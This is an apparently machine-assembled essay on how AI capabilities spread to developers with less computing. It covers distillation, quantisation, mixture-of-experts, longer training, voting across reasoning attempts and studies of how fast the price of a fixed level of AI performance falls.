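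Companies also keep some methods secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same result, but these differences mattered mainly among smaller models. At the frontier, training computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study left out reasoning models and relied on outside estimates of the computation behind the large closed models. Still, it suggests that clever methods are more useful for reproducing an existing ability with less computation than for taking the lead.

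### Three ways to catch up with a tenth of the computing

Many AI developers have about a tenth of the leader's computing resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In that essay, Anson Ho considers three ways such companies might catch up. Each narrows the gap only if it benefits them more than the leader, because doubling everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

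Companies with less computing could invent better methods faster than the leaders, but Ho expects the opposite, if anything. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to use them efficiently, and a failed experiment costs less when training runs are small. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has found several important efficiency improvements. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing, and the richest companies can also hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important methods, including the transformer and reasoning models.

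Copying the leaders' methods is easier. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built one nearly as good within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a developer that learns a new method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing their own research.

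The third way is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho thinks this is the only way that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. The evidence is patchy, but he guesses that distillation can cut the computation needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut computation by two-thirds, a tenfold gap would become a 3.3-fold gap, and the 18 months in the earlier example would fall to about 10.

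Distillation can't give a very small model all of a large one's abilities, though, and the student model may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, it probably also needs practice of its own, which takes computing power. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation has spread through Chinese industry but can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

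The leader can also make distillation harder. Most American developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train rival models. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models this way.

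Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources cited in the same article say the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI's models. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to block, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The surest defence would be to keep the best models private, but then the leader couldn't sell access to them.

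Ho concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier, though a large breakthrough could prove him wrong. He also points out that companies with more computing can run more AI researchers. That could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing stayed the same.

### Spread without training a new model

Most people who use advanced AI will never train a model. They can get new capabilities most quickly by paying the developer for access, which lets someone with a cheap laptop use a frontier model on the day it comes out. The developer keeps control of the model and can watch for misuse.

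Falling costs help people who run models themselves more than they help developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson consider someone with a fixed amount to spend on each token. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, that person can run a model about ten times as large. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the larger model would have taken about a hundred times as much computation to train. The user's gap therefore closes much faster than the follower's, and it disappears when the user can afford to run the best model. This requires someone to make a suitable model available, and a home computer also needs enough memory to hold it.

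When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and the release is practically irreversible. If a company released the weights of an AGI as soon as it finished training, the catch-up formula would no longer matter to anyone with enough hardware to run the AGI. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore depends partly on company strategy, which is hard to predict. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta has since moved toward closed ones. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek released R1, and Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

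Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them, except that only the thief gets the model at first. At 8 bits per parameter, even GLM 5.2 would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal weights. Secret algorithms can also spread when they leak or when employees change jobs, but a rival that learns an algorithm still has to pay for a training run.

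A rival that obtains a model's weights doesn't also get the original developer's chips. With a tenth of the computing power, it can run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. That may be plenty for someone who wants one good assistant, but it is a serious disadvantage for a government defending thousands of computer networks or a company that wants the copies to design the next model.

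## Experiments: making a capable model smaller

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 336 GB, about ten times the memory of the best gaming card. DeepSeek also released several smaller models trained to imitate R1, the smallest of which fits in less than 1 GB. Anyone can download these models, so researchers have tested them more thoroughly than usual. They are probably the best public evidence of how much ability a model keeps when it is made smaller.

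### Distillation

DeepSeek made the smaller models by distillation, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe. It works as follows:

1. R1 answers a large number of questions and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The developers discard answers that are wrong or hard to read, which leaves about 800,000 examples.
3. A smaller model trains on these examples, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write what R1 wrote.

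The smaller models in the table come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Distillation can take as few as 4 billion more tokens, according to Epoch AI. That can be enough because the small model mostly learns how to use knowledge it already has.

AIME is a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, and MATH is a set of easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at about doctoral level.

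| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

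The 32-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's mathematical ability with a twentieth of the parameters. Even the smallest does better on AIME than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, which scored 9.3%.

An easy benchmark can make a small model look much closer to a large one than it is. The smallest model scores 83.9% on MATH and the 32-billion-parameter model 94.3%, so the smallest makes nearly three times as many mistakes. On harder problems the mistakes add up. If solving an AIME problem were like solving seven MATH problems in a row without an error, the 32-billion-parameter model would score 66% on AIME and the smallest 29%. This crude comparison comes within seven points of the real AIME score for every model in the table.

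DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without any examples from R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that this version scored 47.0% on AIME. A small model apparently learns good ways of reasoning more easily by copying them than by trial and error.

Practice after distillation works well, though. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and further practice raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 69.8%, about the same as the distilled model twice its size. The table therefore shows the results of one round of distillation in early 2025, not the best that a model of each size can do.

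The comparison between sizes isn't entirely fair either, because DeepSeek started the two smallest models from versions of Qwen2.5 that already specialised in mathematics. Without that advantage, they would probably have scored lower.

The models score lower on newer exams. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports repeated tests in which the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025. The smallest model's score fell from 28.7% to 22.3%. In *LOCKS* (2026), a paper about handling long texts, the 32-billion-parameter model gets 53.3% on AIME 2026, compared with 72.6% on the 2024 exam. Some of the newer problems may be harder, and the older ones, or close variants, may have been in the training data. The 2026 result comes from one attempt at about 30 questions, so it could easily be off by ten points.

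Small models also seem to need more examples than large ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's models with others that learned from only 1,000 carefully chosen solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 87% on MATH and DeepSeek's scored 91%. At 1.5 billion, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 43% and DeepSeek's scored 82%, although part of that gap is because DeepSeek started from a specialised model.

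Distillation can make a model worse at tasks its training examples don't cover. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that distillation raised logical-reasoning scores by 9.5% for the Qwen models and 19.9% for Meta's Llama models, but raised overall scores by only 1.6% and 2.7%. Several models got worse at understanding text, and some at extracting information from it.

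### Why small models forget facts

GPQA scores fall further than MATH scores as the models shrink. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. R1 scores more than 46 points above that level, and the smallest model scores about 9 points above it. The questions require scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and small models can store less knowledge.

A model can learn a method such as completing the square once and use it on many problems, but it has to store each composer's birthday separately because one birthday doesn't help it work out another. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual information language models can store by training them on invented biographies. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models could store about 2 bits of it per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 375 MB of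 facts if it stored nothing else.

A model also can't work out most facts by reasoning more. R1's rating on competitive programming problems rose from 1,444 in an early version to 2,029 in the final one, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, went from 30.3% to 30.1%.

OpenAI's "mini" models have a similar weakness. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, but that mini models often do much worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. A search engine can make up for some of this, but the model still needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right thing and detect a bad answer.

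### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. One common method divides the parameters into groups of 32, stores one scale for each group, and rounds each parameter to the nearest value the scale allows.

Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.7. With 4 bits, the allowed values can be the multiples of 0.1 from −0.7 to 0.7, so a parameter of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 3 bits, the values are about 0.23 apart, and the same parameter becomes 0.23. With 2 bits, the only values are −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so the parameter becomes 0.

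Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters also adds half a bit per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs 18 GB instead of 16.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested the R1 distillations and other reasoning models on AIME, MATH, GPQA and programming problems. With a good method, storing each parameter in 4 bits reduced accuracy very little. Using fewer bits risked significant losses, depending on the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. One reason 4 bits are usually enough is that a model adds up thousands of products at each step, so rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

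For someone with limited memory, a large model at 4 bits is therefore usually a better choice than a small one at full precision. The 32-billion-parameter distillation at 4 bits takes up about as much memory as the 7-billion-parameter one at 16 bits, and its AIME score before quantisation is 17 points higher. Going down to 2 bits is much less attractive, because the 32-billion-parameter model would then be about as big as the 14-billion-parameter one at 4 bits. Its score before quantisation is only three points higher, so a small loss of accuracy would cancel its advantage.

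Quantisation may harm a model's factual knowledge more than its reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits didn't reduce their models' storage capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of facts per parameter to about 0.7. Their models were storing as many facts as they could, which is the hardest case for quantisation. Even so, a mathematics score may not reflect everything that a 4-bit model has lost.

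Developers can also train a model with very low precision from the start, so that its parameters adjust to that limit during training. In 2025 Microsoft released a 2-billion-parameter model whose main parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1. Its parameters take up about 0.4 GB, and Microsoft reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. Nobody has published a frontier model of this kind.

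### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large blocks of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. In most of R1's layers, the router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert handles every token.

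R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic per token from about 1,340 billion FLOP to 74 billion. The whole model must still be held in memory, because the router selects experts again for each token and may select any of them. Experts don't generally correspond to subjects that people would recognise, so a lawyer couldn't shrink the model by keeping a legal expert and deleting the rest.

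The unused parameters still store facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts per layer stored about three-quarters as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size, while using less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. This suits a data centre, which has plenty of memory and pays for a huge amount of arithmetic, but it helps less on a gaming card, which usually runs out of memory first.

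One way round the problem is to keep the experts in a computer's ordinary memory, which costs less per gigabyte than a graphics card's but is much slower. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer must read about 18.5 GB of R1's parameters for each token. A good desktop computer's memory typically delivers 90 GB per second, so it could produce about five tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read. But few home computers have the 336 GB needed to hold the whole model.

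### Training a small model for longer

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of training computation gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on far more data.

Researchers at Epoch AI later fitted this formula to DeepMind's results:

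loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Too few parameters and too little data each add to the loss, so more data can make up for having fewer parameters.

By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens (20 per parameter). Training the smaller model would take about five times as much computation, but running it would take a quarter of the memory and a quarter of the arithmetic per token. The computation saved would equal the extra training computation after about 10 trillion generated tokens, or 100 days if users generated 100 billion tokens a day.

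Developers do train small models this way. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the number given by the 20-to-1 rule.

Better training can replace some of this data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers published everything needed to reproduce them, including the training data. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on a set of reasoning benchmarks, after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ho says Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size, which is more than its developers claim. The developers also used distillation, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

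Long training offsets some of the savings from quantisation. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that the more data a model has trained on, the more its performance drops when its parameters are rounded afterwards. A small model that has trained for a long time seems to make fuller use of its parameters, so it has less precision to spare.

### Longer reasoning

A small model can also make up for its size by doing more work on each answer. Reasoning models like R1 write out intermediate steps, check them and sometimes start again. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though each answer required considerably more computation.

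Another method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. When Guo and colleagues did this with 64 attempts per problem, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, matching the 32-billion-parameter model's score with 64 attempts. The smallest model's score rose from 28.9% to 52.7%.

A gaming card can work on many of these extra attempts at once, producing a token for every attempt each time it reads the model's parameters. This takes less time than running the attempts one after another. It gives a home user some of the efficiency that a data centre gets from serving many customers, until the text of all the attempts fills the card's memory.

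Voting suits mathematics because correct answers agree, while mistakes tend to differ. If a model usually makes the same mistake, voting selects that mistake. Voting also can't supply a fact the model never stored, and it is hard to use for tasks such as writing a business plan, where answers rarely match.

### Which improvements matter most

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small language models and also found that the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

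That is far smaller than the usual estimate. Ho and colleagues had estimated from a statistical analysis of published models that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' total is only about 76 times at small scale, even after adding other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens.

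Most of the missing gain may come from two changes that help large models much more than small ones. One is the move from LSTMs to transformers. The other is the correction of what *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats as a single mistake. In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation for more parameters, with a smaller increase in data. In 2022, DeepMind showed that data should grow as fast as parameters.

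Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance of data and parameters, and 2.6-fold from everything else they count. These multiply to a total of about 3,400-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure.

The two studies disagree about the importance of scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues considered whether newer algorithms benefit more from extra computation, but found that the effect was negligible in their data. The models in their data grew larger every year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and date. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments separate the two, but only in very small models, so they are better evidence that this extra benefit exists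 than of how large it is.

If some algorithms do work better at large scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts model every year, each with more computation than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the models seem to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, each model is twice as efficient, so there is no yearly progress.

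Estimates of faster progress also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. One commenter objected that the higher figures depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of computation for their ability, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them.

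Improvements that work only at large scale are hard to find without large experiments, because they may look useless in a small model. They could also slow a software-only acceleration of AI research, since the supply of chips would hardly grow while it lasted. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this effect is small. In a hypothetical example, a company triples its training computation in a year and finds that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. The gain would still be 2.5-fold at the previous year's scale. Davidson suggests that AI companies compare algorithms every few months, so computation has little time to grow between comparisons. He urges them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

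### Kaplan's statement about recent progress

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best available, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data gives some outside support for Kaplan's claim. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason.

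This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found that much of the gain from algorithms depends on more computation. They studied only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and their analysis stopped at 2023. Much of the progress since then has come from the practice that follows that stage.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. The finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, with 137 to o3's 149. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's first-stage results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three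 years later, then improved rapidly again in 2026.

Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, but would still need a great deal of computation for experiments, artificial training data and practice. The total for one run excludes the experiments that showed the developer how to do it. Kaplan's figures therefore suggest that copying a frontier model takes less computation than people had assumed, but not that inventing one takes little. They also don't show how many parameters the models have, so they are little help in judging whether one could run on a gaming card.

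### How small can a capable model be?

Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the size of a capable model. The loss formula implies that a model with fewer than about 4.8 billion parameters could never predict text as well as the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens, however much text the smaller model trained on. But that limit applies only to predicting text with the algorithms and data that DeepMind used in 2022. Better methods can lower it, and practice can improve a model's mathematics with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

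Experiments have already produced fairly small models that do some kinds of work well. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which also learned by practice, came within 1.6% of R1 on a broad set of practical tasks, with about a twentieth of the parameters. Ho would be "pretty surprised" if a distilled model could keep the original's broad range of abilities at a hundredth of its size. This is a guess, but the R1 results are consistent with it. The smallest distillation, with about 1/450 of R1's parameters, is much worse at hard mathematics and not much better than guessing on GPQA.

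The limit on facts is probably the firmest. Byrnes first estimated that everything a person knows comes to under 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, a language model would need 50 billion parameters to store that much. At 8 bits each, these would take up 50 GB, more than one RTX 5090 can hold. Rounding them to 4 bits would increase the total to 70 GB, because each parameter would store so much less that the model would need about 140 billion of them. To run on one gaming card, an AGI with a person's general knowledge would have to store facts more compactly than these models did, or look many of them up.

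## Measurement: how fast a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper

In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 reasoning models scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Such price drops are the most direct evidence of how quickly a frontier ability becomes affordable, because the price reflects every kind of saving at once.

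### How to price a fixed ability

Developers usually charge one price per token for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The better studies therefore calculate

cost of a benchmark = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

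and follow the cheapest models that reach a given score.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

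Besides shortening reasoning, developers cut costs by getting the same ability from smaller models, partly through distillation, and by serving models more efficiently. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the predictions are right, the chip reads the large model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. New chips also do more work per dollar. Prices can fall without any technical change if a company that was charging far more than its costs has to match a rival's lower price.

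### How fast prices have fallen

An early study by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The study used prices per token from April 2023 to March 2025, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Epoch AI has since called the study less than ideal evidence, partly for that reason and partly because later models may have been trained on benchmark questions or tuned to do well on them.

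Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmarks and got lower figures. They collected old prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

Here c is the yearly change in price at fixed performance. The analysis excludes any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a customer who cared only about price and score would never choose it. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a practice version of AIME, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% range includes both a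 price rise and a 32-fold fall.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The fall was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

Prices also fall more slowly the longer an ability has existed. The price of a given level of performance falls at about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

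This slowing probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. The opening example works out to a fall of about 80-fold a year, but it starts soon after the ability first appeared. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which models had reached long before.

Few customers always buy the cheapest model that would do the job. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market with a price index like those that government statisticians publish. The index uses 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026. Prices of individual models fell only about 10% a year. The larger saving came from new models that were better but cost about the same. When Zhu counted better quality as a price cut, the price per token roughly halved each year.

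Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper. The data on tokens per task cover a shorter period, so this evidence is weaker than the data on price per token. Still, the average customer's bill may not fall as fast as the best available price.

These studies all use benchmarks to decide which models are equally good. Zhu tested how much that matters by excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The model rankings hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for ranking models and still give a misleading rate of price decline.

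List prices also differ from what customers pay and from what the service costs to provide. Large customers get discounts, so actual prices have probably fallen faster than listed ones. But a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price decline.

### How much of the fall is technical

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of technology on prices from the effect of competition. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to these models, so none can charge much more than they cost to run. The price of a fixed level of performance from these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

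The cost of a fixed amount of chip performance fell about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). Dividing the overall annual drop in price by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better serving methods. Comparing open-weight models with the full set of models then gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition.

| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
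|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition and other differences | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

By this calculation, algorithms improved at almost the same rate on both benchmarks, and the faster fall on AIME came from the last factor. That factor may include more than competition, because it would also include any technical savings that only the developers of closed models had found.

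The threefold estimate for algorithms is also uncertain. Its 90% range on GPQA is 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate depends on leaving out models that were poor value. With all open-weight models included, it falls to 1.9 on AIME and to 0.85 on GPQA, where a figure below 1 would mean algorithms had got worse. Gundlach and colleagues explain this by saying that many developers are trying to make models faster or better at other things, not cheaper on these tests. This is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes the best-value models and not a typical new one.

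### Why estimates of training efficiency differ

Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year with two others. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Epoch AI measured the computation needed to train them.

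Making a model cheaper to train doesn't make it cheaper to use by the same factor. Suppose a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same ability with a sixth of the training computation, and the developer shrinks the model and its training data by the same factor. The model then has about 1/√6, or two-fifths, as many parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 times less arithmetic. Shorter reasoning and speculative decoding make a model cheaper to use without making it cheaper to train.

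Estimates of training efficiency alone also vary, mainly because researchers hold different measures of performance fixed. The roughly threefold estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text after the first stage of training. The sixfold estimate uses benchmark scores, so it also includes gains from later training.

MIRI's estimate of up to 60-fold a year concerns catching up, meaning how quickly the minimum training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Across the 12 levels measured, the rate ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. The earlier objection that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 caused the high figures was mostly wrong, because without those two models the median is still 16 and the average is 44.

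Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up figure is therefore more useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could train a model as good as today's best, though 60 is probably too high even for that. Using it to predict how fast the leader will improve would be a mistake.

### The $1 billion workload

Genewein and colleagues project their fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed AI workload over the next decade. For a workload that costs $1 billion today,

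cost after n years = $1 billion ÷ 4^n

The workload costs $1 billion ÷ 4,096, or about $244,000, after six years, about $15,000 after eight, and $954 after ten. If this is right, almost anyone will eventually be able to afford jobs that only a large company can pay for now. AI can already convert a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, according to Genewein and colleagues.

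Small differences in the yearly rate make an enormous difference over a decade:

| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | $88 million | $17 million |
| 2-fold | $16 million | $980,000 |
| 4-fold | $244,000 | $954 |
| 13-fold | $207 | Less than 1 cent |

The 13-fold annual average is too high to extend for ten years, since it would cut the cost of a $1 billion job to less than a cent. A fourfold annual fall is much more reasonable, because it is close to the 4.7-fold fall that Roodman and Bye found for abilities that were two years old. But they also found that the fall slows as abilities age, and it may keep slowing.

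Most of the projected saving depends on better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving tomorrow and chips kept improving on trend, the workload would still cost $17 million in 2036. Researchers have good price data only from 2023 onward and rougher evidence from late 2021, so a ten-year projection covers more than twice as long as the observed trend.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the fall in cost might slow. A model below some number of parameters probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so some of the measured saving may not carry over to real jobs.

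### The best model keeps getting more expensive

The price of frontier performance has risen even as the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each of their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on the ARC-AGI benchmark. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best available result becomes ten times as expensive.

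On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending per question. Spending mattered much less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best models improved only 12–14% faster than they would have at constant cost.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%. Mid-range models offered about 90% of the ability for a sixth of the cost. Customers have also responded to lower prices by using far more AI. Token use rose more than 25-fold in a year, so their bills may not fall even when tokens get cheaper.

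The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last, because training by practice improves a model largely by teaching it to make good use of longer answers, which users pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular ability falls so fast that the burden is temporary. A complex programming job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

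Both points can be true, and which one matters depends on whether the customer can wait. A company that wants to automate its bookkeeping can wait for the price to fall, but one defending its network may not be able to, because attackers will use the newest models as soon as they can afford them.

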